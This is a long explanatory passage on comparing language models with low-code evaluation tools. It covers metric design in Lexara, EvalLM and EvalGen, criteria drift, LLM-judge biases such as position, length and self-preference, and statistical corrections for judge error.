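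Open-weight models are safer in this respect. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with powerful enough computers can keep running it after other companies stop offering it. Users of closed models depend on the provider, although OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

A model can change under the same name even before it retires. *LLMbench* warns that providers may change a model's weights or safety filters without fully documenting it. Recording a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07" instead of "gpt-5" identifies more clearly which model produced an answer, but doesn't rule out such changes.

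The best time to compare the models side by side is therefore before the shutdown date, while both still work. OpenAI advises customers to send representative requests to the old model and its replacement, then compare the outputs, speed and cost. To do this, the manager would run each of the thirty drafts through both models several times and save every rewrite.

Providers also retire the models used as LLM judges. If a new judge is stricter than the old one, this month's rewrites will score lower than last month's even if they are just as polite. The manager can correct for this by having the new judge score last month's rewrites too, if they were saved.

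### What a user should be able to export

To run a comparison again somewhere else, a user needs:

- the test cases, with every turn, reference answer and label
- the prompt templates and system prompts, with their blanks intact
- the exact model versions, the temperature and the number of runs
- the metrics, including any scripts and pass marks, and each judge's model and instructions

To check an old result after a model becomes unavailable, the user needs the full text of every output from every run, with its date and individual scores, because outputs can't be rescored from a table of averages. Any explanations the judge gave for its scores are also worth keeping.

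*LLMbench* can export a comparison as JSON, plain text or PDF, along with the model's name, the temperature and the time. The PDF is pleasant to read, but the JSON is much easier to load into another tool. LLMbench keeps its comparison history in the user's browser, so clearing the browser's stored data could erase months of unexported work.

The manager should test the export while the tool and the models are still available, for example by loading the file into a second tool and rerunning a single draft. If the order numbers or the judge's instructions are missing, the manager can still copy them by hand.

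## How are the outputs scored, and who decides what counts as good?

Low-code tools offer three main kinds of metric: fixed rules, similarity to a reference answer, and LLM judges that follow written instructions. To see how they differ, suppose an employee at the shop drafts "Order 4417 is late. Not our fault. You'll get it Friday." A model rewrites this as "We're sorry that order 4417 is late. It should reach you on Thursday." The rewrite is polite but gives the wrong day.

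A fixed rule that looks for "4417" passes the rewrite, and so does an 80-word limit. Rules give the same result every time, and anyone who can read them can check them, but they detect only what someone thought to specify. Rules that search for a word also ignore its context. If the manager writes a rule that fails every email containing "refund" to catch promises of refunds, it will also fail "Unfortunately, we can't offer a refund."

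A similarity score compares the rewrite with the manager's reference answer, perhaps "We apologize that order 4417 is late. It will arrive on Friday." Some methods count shared words. Others use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and measure how closely the two lists match. Either way, the rewrite will probably score well because it differs from the reference mainly in one word. A good rewrite with entirely different wording may score lower.

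An LLM judge can assess politeness, and it can catch a wrong delivery date if the manager tells it to check. Its scores depend on how the manager words the instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) includes instructions for a judge to score a response on each criterion with a whole number from 0 to 4. A stricter version tells the same model to reserve 4 for flawless work and to choose the lower score when unsure between two. That last instruction alone could lower a rewrite's score from 3 to 2.

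Judges can also fail to follow their instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 health conversations in which researchers reversed the meaning of the criterion and left the response unchanged. A judge that followed the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. The actual judge did so for only 16.8% of responses from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so faulty reversals may explain some of the unchanged verdicts, although the researchers inspected the criteria by hand.

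### Partial credit in Lexara

Lexara uses all three kinds of metric. Rules compare the model's chart with the reference chart, and a similarity score compares the two explanations. An LLM judge rates the explanation from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including coherence and insight. Palani and Setlur put examples based on the analysts' ratings into the judge's instructions to show what the scores mean. For example, "Sales increased" earns a 2 for insight, while an answer that breaks down growth by region and suggests a cause earns a 5.

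The similarity score drops to zero if the explanations contradict each other, which guards against errors like the wrong delivery day. If the reference is "Profit climbed 8% year-over-year", "Profit improved year-over-year" scores 70 because it omits the amount. "Revenue grew 8%" scores 0 because it describes the wrong measure.

The chart metrics run from 0 to 100. *Data fidelity* measures whether the chart shows the right data:

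- 100 if it matches the expected data exactly
- 70 if the rows and fields are right but there is a minor difference in the calculation, such as a count instead of a sum
- 0 otherwise

Suppose the shop sold 200 items in 90 orders. A chart that counts the orders instead of adding up the items shows 90 and scores 70. A chart that omits 20 of 100 expected rows scores 0. The analysts disagreed about the first kind of error. One, who saw a count instead of a sum, said "It's not a big deal", while another said that a chart labeled as profit that actually counted rows was "a fail for me". A score of 70 is closer to the first view, and a team that shares the second would want a different score.

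*Chart type* depends on Show Me, a feature of the data software Tableau that ranks suitable charts for a given set of fields. (Palani and Setlur work at Tableau's research group.)

- 100 if the model chose the top-ranked chart
- 50 if it chose another chart on the list
- 0 if its chart isn't on the list

For sales over time, a line chart scores 100 and an area chart 50. The published formula uses only the fields from the reference answer, not its chart type. So if the manager explicitly asks for an area chart, a model that draws one still gets 50, while a model that draws a line chart gets 100. The score is based on Tableau's ranking rather than the user's request, even though one of the analysts complained about asking for a scatter plot and getting a bar chart.

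*Axis accuracy* is more gradual. For each axis, let $s$ be the similarity between the expected and actual field names, from 0 to 1, and let $t$ be 1 if the two fields hold the same type of data and 0 if they don't. The axis then gets

$$a = 0.9s + 0.1t$$

and the chart gets the average of its two axes:

$$\text{axis accuracy} = 100 \times \frac{a_x + a_y}{2}$$

Lexara halves the result if the axes are swapped, and multiplies it by 0.7 if the scale or starting point is wrong.

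Suppose the manager expects sales by order date and the model plots sales by ship date. Palani and Setlur give the two field names a similarity of 0.77, and both fields hold dates, so the horizontal axis gets 0.9 × 0.77 + 0.1 = 0.793. The sales axis is correct and gets 1. The chart scores about 90, or about 63 if the sales axis also fails to start at zero when it should. A score of 90 is too high if the manager wanted to know how many orders came in before Christmas, because some of those orders shipped in January.

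Lexara measures name similarity by counting the words two names share after trimming word endings. "Revenue" and "Sales" share no words, so Lexara treats them as related only if the data file lists one as an alternative name for the other. Whoever prepares that file therefore helps decide which answers count as nearly right.

The penalty for swapped axes doesn't work as described in the published formula. Suppose the reference has regions along the bottom and sales up the side, and the model reverses them, which only turns the bar chart sideways. The analysts thought a swap deserved a moderate score. But the formula compares "Region" with "Sales" on each axis, and because the two share neither a word nor a data type, the score is 0 even before the penalty halves it. The swapped chart would get the intended 50 only if the program matched up the fields before comparing them.

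### How a missing color scores 80

Another of Lexara's metrics concerns *visual encodings*, the ways in which a chart shows data besides position. It covers five channels: color, shape, opacity, text and size. If the reference or the model's chart uses a channel, that channel's score is

$$0.3p + 0.4n + 0.1t + 0.2b$$

where each part runs from 0 to 100. Here $p$ is 100 if both charts use the channel and 50 if only the model's does, $n$ is the similarity of the field names, $t$ is 100 if the data types match, and $b$ rates the design. If a model correctly colors a chart by sales but uses unrelated colors instead of a gradient, it gets full marks for everything except design, and the channel scores 80.

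If neither chart uses a channel, it scores 100. The final score is the average of all five channels.

Now suppose the manager asks for monthly sales with a differently colored line for each region. The model draws every line in the same color, so nobody can tell the regions apart. Color was the only channel the reference used, and it scores 0. The other four get 100 each for being absent from both charts, and the metric comes to

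$$\frac{0 + 4 \times 100}{5} = 80.$$

Averaging only the channels that either chart used would give 0. The model failed the only part of the task that this metric covers, but most people would read a score of 80 as good.

An unexpected but helpful channel can cost nearly as much. When thousands of points overlap, making them partly transparent improves a scatter plot. If the reference doesn't include transparency, the formula gives that channel at most 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 35, and the chart's average falls from 100 to 87. (Palani and Setlur's own example gives this channel 80, which doesn't match their formula.)

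Lexara's filter and sort metrics also give 100 when a feature is absent from both charts. This is reasonable because a model that avoids adding unrequested filters deserves some credit, and one analyst complained about a model that added one for 2024. But a model that never filters anything gets the same credit. If the reference needs no filter, sort order or color, a blank chart can score 100 on all three metrics. This may partly explain why one person in the two-week trial found that "Empty graphs still got high scores". Showing "not applicable" and leaving the feature out of the average would avoid the problem, and a separate count of unrequested filters would still show which models add them.

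Choosing weights raises the same issue in simpler metrics. Tableau (2025) defines the accuracy of its AI system as half factuality and half relevance, and calls the split a design decision. Under this formula, an entirely relevant but entirely false answer scores 0.5, and so does a true answer to a different question. The shop manager might reasonably consider the false answer much worse.

### Writing criteria in ordinary language

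Some of Lexara's participants wanted metrics it didn't have, such as readability and tone. *EvalLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that lets users define their own criteria. Each criterion has a name and a description, for example "Courtesy: The email sounds respectful and doesn't blame the customer." Users can also adapt criteria from a built-in dictionary based on earlier research.

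EvalLM compares the outputs of two prompts. For each input, an LLM judge receives the general task, the input, both outputs and the list of criteria, but not the prompts, so their wording can't influence it. For each criterion, the judge explains how the outputs differ, picks out the relevant passages and gives each output a score out of 10. The interface shows which output won, or a tie, and adds a question mark if the scores were close. Users can repeat the judgment several times and take the majority result.

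Kim and colleagues chose not to have users describe what each score means, because they thought it would take too much effort and because model-written descriptions sometimes made the judgments worse in early tests. The manager therefore defines courtesy but leaves the difference between a 6 and a 7 to the judge.

The explanations help users notice when the judge has applied a criterion in a way they didn't intend. In Kim and colleagues' example, a designer is testing prompts that explain science to children. Two LLM judges keep disagreeing about "Language Simplicity", and she finds that one of them also counts sentence complexity. She only cares about the words, so she changes the criterion to "Simple Vocabulary".

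EvalLM can also suggest how to clarify a criterion, merge two that overlap or split one that is too broad. One participant in its user study accepted a suggestion to split "Engagingness" into "Simplicity" and "Creativity". If all criteria count equally, splitting one in two doubles its influence and can change the result. Kim and colleagues noticed a related problem in their own tests, where equal weights made readability count as much as avoiding a wrong medical diagnosis.

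They also tested whether detailed criteria make a judge agree more with people, using 19 writing and role-play requests for which people had already compared the answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 69.9% of the time when it just picked the better answer, 63.9% with general criteria, and 71.3% with criteria adapted to each request. With only 19 requests, these small differences are weak evidence that adding criteria helps much. In about 16% of 194 explanations, the judge considered something outside the criterion, often how detailed the outputs were.

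*EvalAssist* (2025) presents a similar tool, where users try out a criterion on a few examples before applying it widely. They can rate outputs one at a time against a rubric or compare them in pairs. To evaluate a large data set, however, they have to download and run a code notebook.

### How EvalGen chooses checks

Users of these tools have to state their criteria and then find out whether the judge applies them properly. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool inside ChainForge that helps with both. EvalGen uses a person's grades to choose among several versions of each check.

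1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes yes-or-no criteria, such as "keeps the order number". The user can edit or delete them, add others, and choose code or an LLM judge for each. Users can also write the criteria themselves, or grade at least five outputs before seeing any suggestions.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate checks for each criterion. For "sounds courteous", the candidates might be differently worded instructions for a judge. EvalGen runs the candidates on all the outputs and discards any code that crashes.
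3. In the meantime, the user gives outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. EvalGen alternates between outputs that are likely to be bad and outputs that are likely to be good, going by the checks they fail. Failing a check that nearly everything else passes is a strong sign of a bad output, whereas failing a check that everything fails means nothing.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with the grades. A report card shows how closely the chosen checks match them, individually and as a set.

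EvalGen measures agreement with two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of bad outputs that a check fails, which should be high. The *false failure rate* (FFR) is the share of good outputs that it fails, which should be low. The two combine into a score called alignment:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times \text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{FFR})}{\text{coverage} + (1 - \text{FFR})}$$

Suppose the manager grades 16 rewrites and finds ten good and six bad. One check fails five of the bad rewrites and three of the good ones, so its coverage is 0.83, its FFR is 0.3 and its alignment is 0.76. A second check fails three bad rewrites and no good ones, so its alignment is 0.67. EvalGen would normally choose the first. But users can set a limit on false failures, and under the 20% limit used in Shankar and colleagues' user study, it would choose the second.

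A thumbs-down doesn't record which criterion the output failed. If most of the manager's bad rewrites are rude and only one is too long, a perfect word-count check will have low coverage because it correctly passes the short, rude ones. Four of the nine people in the study wanted to grade each criterion separately, which would fix this problem but take longer.

Shankar and colleagues first tested EvalGen without outside users. Two of them graded 84 summaries of medical conversations and 100 product descriptions, all written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team then compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier program that chooses both criteria and checks automatically. For EvalGen, the researchers picked the criteria and supplied just 16 grades per task.

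On the product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine caught 49%. Each set also wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On the medical summaries, EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five, but each set caught only 33% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 10% of the good ones. Human choices made EvalGen's set of checks smaller for both tasks and better for the product descriptions. Even the best available checks missed two-thirds of the bad medical summaries, which would be a serious problem for anyone relying on them to keep patients' personal details out.

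### Criteria drift

In the user study, nine practitioners each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes. All of them could program and had built software with language models, so the study doesn't show how EvalGen would work for people who can't code. They started with a prompt that asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to find up to three well-known people, organizations or other named entities in each of 100 tweets and to leave out hashtags.

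Eight of the nine people were pleased with the criteria that EvalGen suggested, but the group was much less sure about the final checks. Asked to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that the checks matched their grades, four people gave 5 or 6 and four gave 3 or less.

Much of the trouble was that people were unsure of their own standards. Five of them wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of errors they hadn't anticipated, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two at first rejected any answer with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, they decided it was enough for most entities to be proper nouns.

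The ban on hashtags was also ambiguous. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike in the answer at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the sign. It matched the second person's grades but not the first's, and more grading couldn't help because every candidate check was based on the same reading of the rule. A third participant thought it was hard to know what you want until you see the output.

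Shankar and colleagues coined the term criteria drift for this. The problem is circular because people also need criteria before they can grade. Other small studies have found much the same. Kim and colleagues interviewed eight prompt designers, some of whom added criteria after noticing unexpected flaws. *MetricMate* (Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) also describes users who struggle to state their criteria and whose definitions change. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), 12 people with experience of LLM judges refined a model's scores for texts such as résumés and essays. They too discovered criteria as they worked, and one asked, "are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?"

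Drift is a problem for anyone who fixes the criteria before seeing outputs, as teams often do when they write a rubric or reference answers. The manager may not think to forbid invented excuses until a model blames a snowstorm in July, and until then no metric will check for them. A new model may also make mistakes that the old one never made, so criteria that worked for one comparison may be incomplete for the next.

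Drift in the manager's standards can also distort the comparison. If the manager grades all of one model's rewrites in the morning and all of another's in the afternoon, and becomes stricter in between, the second model will look worse even when the two are equally good. Mixing the rewrites and hiding which model wrote each one would spread the change across both models.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never fully settle, and compare graders to judges in court, who keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. A 40-minute session is too short to test this. Someone who has graded customer emails for months might have much more stable standards than someone seeing a task for the first time.

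### The risk of fitting criteria to the outputs

People who change the criteria after seeing the outputs may lower their standards to match what the model can do. The two participants who relaxed their rule from "all" to "most" proper nouns may have done this because they got used to GPT-3.5 Turbo's mistakes, or they may have realized that the first rule was too strict and an occasional common noun did no harm. It's unclear from the study which happened. The difference matters in a comparison, because a stronger model that returned only proper nouns would get no credit for it under the relaxed rule.

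If the manager reads only one model's rewrites while writing the criteria, the list will cover that model's typical faults and miss the other's. The first model might then lose points for apologizing too often, even though the second isn't penalized for being vague about delivery dates.

When a check is chosen from several candidates using only a few grades, it may win partly by luck. Suppose five candidate checks each have a 70% chance of agreeing with the manager on any given rewrite. A particular check has about a 10% chance of agreeing on at least 14 of 16 rewrites, but there is about a 41% chance that at least one of the five will. That check would appear to be at least 87% accurate and then do worse on new emails. The 41% figure assumes that the checks' errors are independent. Checks written by the same model probably make similar mistakes, which would lower it.

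The grades may also be poor measures of quality. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating model outputs relied on superficial features such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few general impressions. If the manager tends to approve longer emails, EvalGen will favor checks that do the same, and the report card will show this as good alignment.

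*Who's Keeping Score?* presents Attune, a tool designed to derive its scoring criteria from the data. Attune compares texts in pairs, assigns scores that fit those comparisons, and then works out criteria and rules that the user can edit. Users can also give some texts the scores they think are right, and Attune tracks how well its scores match. This is a useful measure of progress, but if users keep adjusting the rules to fit those texts, a good match no longer shows that the rules will work on others.

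The manager can get most of the benefit of drift while limiting these risks. At the start, the manager should fix the requirements that don't depend on seeing any outputs, such as keeping the order number and the delivery date. For the rest, the manager can grade a mixed, anonymous sample of rewrites from every configuration and revise the criteria freely. Once the criteria seem stable, the manager should regrade the sample, choose the checks, and run the comparison on drafts that weren't used to develop them. With only thirty drafts, the manager might use ten to develop the criteria and twenty to compare the models. Twenty is a small test, but the result will be more trustworthy than one from thirty drafts that also shaped the criteria.

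If a new kind of failure appears during the final comparison, the manager can add a criterion for it, but should then apply that criterion to every configuration and confirm the result on further drafts.

Comparisons over longer periods also need to account for changes in the grader's standards. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a study in which people rated research ideas in two waves, with some of the same ideas in both. Any change in the ratings of the repeated ideas reflected a change in the raters, so the researchers could subtract it from the second wave's ratings. The manager could do the same by regrading a few old rewrites, much as a new LLM judge can rescore them. If those average 4.0 in March and 3.5 in September, the manager has become half a point stricter. New rewrites that average 3.8 in September would count as about 4.3 by March's standards.

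## How far can an automatic judge be trusted?

An LLM judge works only from what the tool puts in its prompt. In *per-output scoring*, the prompt contains one answer. For the shop's emails, the prompt might contain the employee's draft, one rewrite and the criterion "keeps the delivery date", and the judge returns a yes or no. Other judges return a score on a scale, and Lexara's adds a short justification. In pairwise comparison, the prompt contains two rewrites of the same draft, labeled A and B, and the judge returns "A", "B" or "tie".

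A pairwise verdict can depend on which answer comes first, and per-output scores can bunch too closely to distinguish the outputs. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten recent models rated lists of story ideas from 1 to 7. Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3 put at least 81% of their ratings for every quality on two neighboring scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that per-output scores can also shift with the order in which the rubric lists the possible marks.

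### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, gave 21 judges pairs of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons that experts had already made. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders, so an unbiased one would pick the first answer about half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.2 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.4 and GPT-5.4 by 8.3. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was off by 19.2, which means it chose its favored position about 69% of the time. (Norman and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4, which may do better with it on.)

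Repeating the judgment doesn't expose this bias. Qwen 3 8B was also the most consistent judge in the study, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, because the bias kept leading it to the same choice.

A low average bias can be misleading too. If changing the order of the answers pushes ten verdicts toward the first answer and ten others toward the second, the average bias is zero but twenty verdicts are unreliable. When the order changed, the median judge reversed 9% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set whose questions have objectively correct answers.

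Bias measured on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested three judges on summaries, reports 908 pairs where the order affected Haiku's verdict. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent pairs and a much weaker lean toward the second summary. The manager would therefore have to test a judge on emails to know how it treats them.

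### Length and formatting

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias, which is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. For every judge, the correlation between its verdicts and the difference in answer length was below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) found a considerable bias toward longer answers in some models. Soumik had a model pad 50 answers to nearly three times their length without adding facts, then subtracted the share of verdicts for the short version from the share for the long one. The difference was +44 percentage points for Llama 3.3 70B, +40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −4, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter version, at −12.

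Gemini 2.5 Pro was in both studies, with a correlation of 0.0025 in one and a 40-point preference in the other. Ordinary pairs of answers differ in quality as well as length, which can hide a preference for length, whereas Soumik's padded pairs keep the content nearly constant. The shop's comparison is probably closer to Soumik's test, because most of the rewrites will be acceptable and one model may write more.

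Formatting had a larger effect. Soumik showed the judges the same content in plain prose and in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Four of the five judges preferred the formatted version by 40 to 76 points, and GPT-4o by 10. Two people who compared 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, against 73% to 97% for those four judges. A judge might therefore give a model extra marks for putting bullet points in an apology to a customer, when a person wouldn't.

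### Do judges favor their own answers?

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs too highly. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models answer medical questions and then mark all the answers against yes-or-no criteria. After adjustment for each judge's general leniency, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B nearly 11. The Llama judges showed no clear preference for their own answers. These figures are estimates, because the reference marks came from a majority vote of five models rather than from doctors.

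For programming tasks, Pombal and colleagues could run the code to see whether it worked. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to approve its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. But 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so this ratio describes only a small number of errors.

A judge's preference for its own outputs can extend to those of other models in its family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four older model families make 9,312 pairwise judgments, never of their own outputs. Because some families wrote better answers, the study compared the support each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Familiarity may explain part of this. On average, judges assigned each token of their own family's text about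 twice the probability they assigned to tokens of other text, and adjusting for that reduced the family effect by 61%.

A judge's uncertainty can explain much of what looks like self-preference, since a judge that answered a question wrongly may not know enough to recognize the right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On reading-comprehension questions, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average 35% chance of winning, only 6.5 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. Across the earlier experiments that Roytburg and colleagues repeated, mostly with older models, uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

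Pombal and colleagues checked for something similar by grouping the programming answers by how hard they were to judge. GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 to between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, so difficulty didn't fully explain it.

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the test by having each of ten models choose 20 story ideas from the same 200 sentences. All ten models then rated the lists. Kimi K2.6 gave its own lists an average of 4.88 and the other models' lists 3.79, but nearly every other judge liked Kimi's lists too. After adjusting for the quality of the lists and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose scores fell within a narrow range, the researchers found no overall self-preference.

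Self-preference returned when the prompt included labels. Calling a list "your own selection" rather than the work of another language model raised its score by about 0.4 points out of 7, whether or not the label was true. Tools should therefore hide the author of each output from the judge. Apart from this effect, self-preference seems real in some models but smaller than the raw comparisons suggest. A bias of a few points won't matter if one configuration is far ahead, but it could decide a close comparison.

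### Do Lexara's scores match people's?

Palani and Setlur checked Lexara's metrics on 120 responses, chosen to cover low, medium and high scores and different kinds of request. Two people scored each response on every metric. Palani and Setlur compared the two people's scores with each other, then compared Lexara's scores with the average of the two.

For the first comparison they used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, the measure of agreement mentioned earlier. Ordinary kappa is

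$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ the share expected by chance. It treats every disagreement as equally bad. With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to its size, so on a five-point scale, marks of 4 and 5 count as a quarter of the disagreement between 1 and 5. The two raters' kappas ranged from 0.45 to 0.78 for the visual metrics and from 0.46 to 0.80 for the language metrics. This is moderate to good agreement, but between two people. It doesn't show whether Lexara agrees with either of them.

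The second comparison used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores put the responses in the same order. If there are no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of responses and $d$ is the difference between a response's two ranks. If a person and a judge rank five rewrites the same way except for swapping the top two, the sum of $d^2$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.9. The measure ignores how high the scores are. If people give three rewrites 1, 2 and 3, and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, $\rho$ is a perfect 1. With a pass mark of 3, however, the judge would pass all three and the people only one.

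Lexara's four language metrics that use the LLM judge had correlations of 0.57 to 0.71 with the raters. Palani and Setlur describe these as comparable to the agreement between the two raters, but they measured that agreement with kappa, which isn't on the same scale as a correlation. Lexara's highest correlation, 0.82, was for the metric that checks whether the explanation states the right facts. A program calculates that score by comparing embeddings, so it isn't evidence about the LLM judge.

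Both raters had used Lexara during the two-week trial, and Palani and Setlur trained them on ten practice responses. The raters may have learned to score the way Lexara does, which would raise the correlations. Palani and Setlur acknowledge this and suggest repeating the test with independent experts. They also found that Lexara's average scores ranked ten models much as the six trial participants did, with correlations of 0.79 for charts and 0.74 for language. Those participants had been looking at Lexara's scores for two weeks, so their opinions weren't independent either.

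In one case, the raters and the automatic judge disagreed about a bar chart that had the right data and filters but no tooltips, the small boxes that show exact values when the pointer is over a bar. The raters marked it down because the data was harder to explore without them. The judge gave it a fairly high score for interactivity because the chart had appeared and its specification was valid. But Lexara's published formula for interactivity gives 0 to a chart that lacks the expected tooltips, so either the reference didn't include them or the program doesn't follow the formula.

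Agreement percentages also need careful interpretation. Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts' verdicts on 85% of MT-Bench pairs but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but if the three verdicts were equally common, chance would produce agreement a third of the time, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably arises because the percentage leaves out pairs the experts called ties. A judge that does well on clear cases may be much worse at recognizing when two answers are equally good.

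Agreement also depends on the task. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench (0.47) but one of the lowest on JudgeBench (0.28). Claude Opus 4.6 was near the top on both.

### How judge errors can reverse a ranking

Suppose the manager has a judge pass or fail each rewrite. The *observed rate* is the share that the judge passes, and the *true rate* is the share that a careful person would pass. *Sensitivity* is the share of good rewrites that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad rewrites that it fails. (For a check in EvalGen, specificity is the coverage, and sensitivity is one minus the false failure rate.)

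The judge's passes consist of good rewrites that it rightly passed and bad ones that it missed:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to LLM judges.

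Suppose the judge passes 80% of model A's rewrites and 78% of model B's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The true rates are

$$\text{A: } \frac{0.80 + 0.6 - 1}{0.9 + 0.6 - 1} = 80\% \qquad \text{B: } \frac{0.78 + 0.8 - 1}{0.9 + 0.8 - 1} \approx 83\%.$$

Of every 100 rewrites by A, 80 are good, and the judge passes 72 of those and 8 of the 20 bad ones. The 8 good rewrites it rejects offset the 8 bad ones it passes, so A's observed pass rate matches its true rate of 80%. B is better than A but looks worse because the judge catches more of B's bad rewrites.

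The ranking reverses because the judge makes different errors on the two models. If its sensitivity and specificity were the same for both, and added up to more than 1, the observed rates would keep the true order but show a smaller gap. Self-preference does more harm to a ranking than equal leniency because it lowers specificity for one candidate, as when GPT-5 passed its own failing code more often than other models' failing code.

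The correction fails when the judge's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, because the judge then passes good and bad outputs equally often and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is just above 1, the estimate is very unstable. With a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.5, a change of one percentage point in the observed pass rate moves the estimate by ten points. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes a judge that does better than guessing.

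Small samples can make the estimated true rate unreliable even with a good judge. If the manager grades thirty of A's rewrites and finds six bad ones, the judge might catch four of them, for a specificity of 0.67. Catching one more or one fewer would make it 0.83 or 0.5. With the same sensitivity and observed rate as before, A's estimated true rate could range from 75% to 86%, which is much wider than the gap between the models. Sampling error can even produce an impossible estimate, such as the "true" rate of 107% that results from an observed rate of 95%, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8.

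The correction also can't help when a judge finds no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that recognized only about a fifth of the kinds of failure in conversations with automated transaction systems, and reported a failure rate of 0% for one batch. If such a judge never raises false alarms, the formula estimates a true failure rate of zero, however many failures the judge missed. Only people checking the conversations could find them. The one-in-five figure couldn't have been used in the formula anyway, because it was based on kinds of failure, while the failure rate was based on individual turns.

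Finally, the error rates have to apply to the outputs being tested. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the judge errs in the same way on all of them. That assumption failed for A and B. Researchers sometimes have to make it without testing it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a judge identified similar comments in 65,704 pairs drawn from reviews of scientific papers. The sample used to measure its errors had no pairs in which people wrote both comments, so the researchers assumed the same error rates applied to those pairs.

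### Which safeguards work?

Soumik's study includes the most direct test of several common safeguards. Five judges released in 2024 and 2025 chose between pairs of answers under different procedures. The first number in each cell is the percentage agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The second is the same measure for about 200 LLMBar pairs, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

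| Judge | Plain prompt | Order swapped | Rubric | Step-by-step reasoning | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 / 74 | 59 / 70 | 60 / 74 | 65 / 87 | 70 / 78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 / 80 | 68 / 79 | 66 / 82 | 66 / 83 | 71 / 81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 / 84 | 67 / 76 | 66 / 84 | 66 / 84 | 66 / 77 |
| GPT-4o | 65 / 73 | 67 / 62 | 64 / 72 | 65 / 76 | 66 / 65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65 / 67 | 68 / 60 | 67 / 59 | 66 / 71 | 70 / 54 |

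Swapping the order means having the judge compare the same two answers twice, in opposite orders, and recording a tie if the verdicts conflict. This reliably detects position bias and keeps a judge that chooses by position from favoring either model overall. It doesn't reliably make the verdicts more accurate. Agreement rose slightly on MT-Bench but fell for every judge on LLMBar, because the procedure turned some correct verdicts into ties. In Awuni and colleagues' study, 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the order changed and so became ties. With that many reversals, the manager would do better to change the judge than to trust the remaining verdicts.

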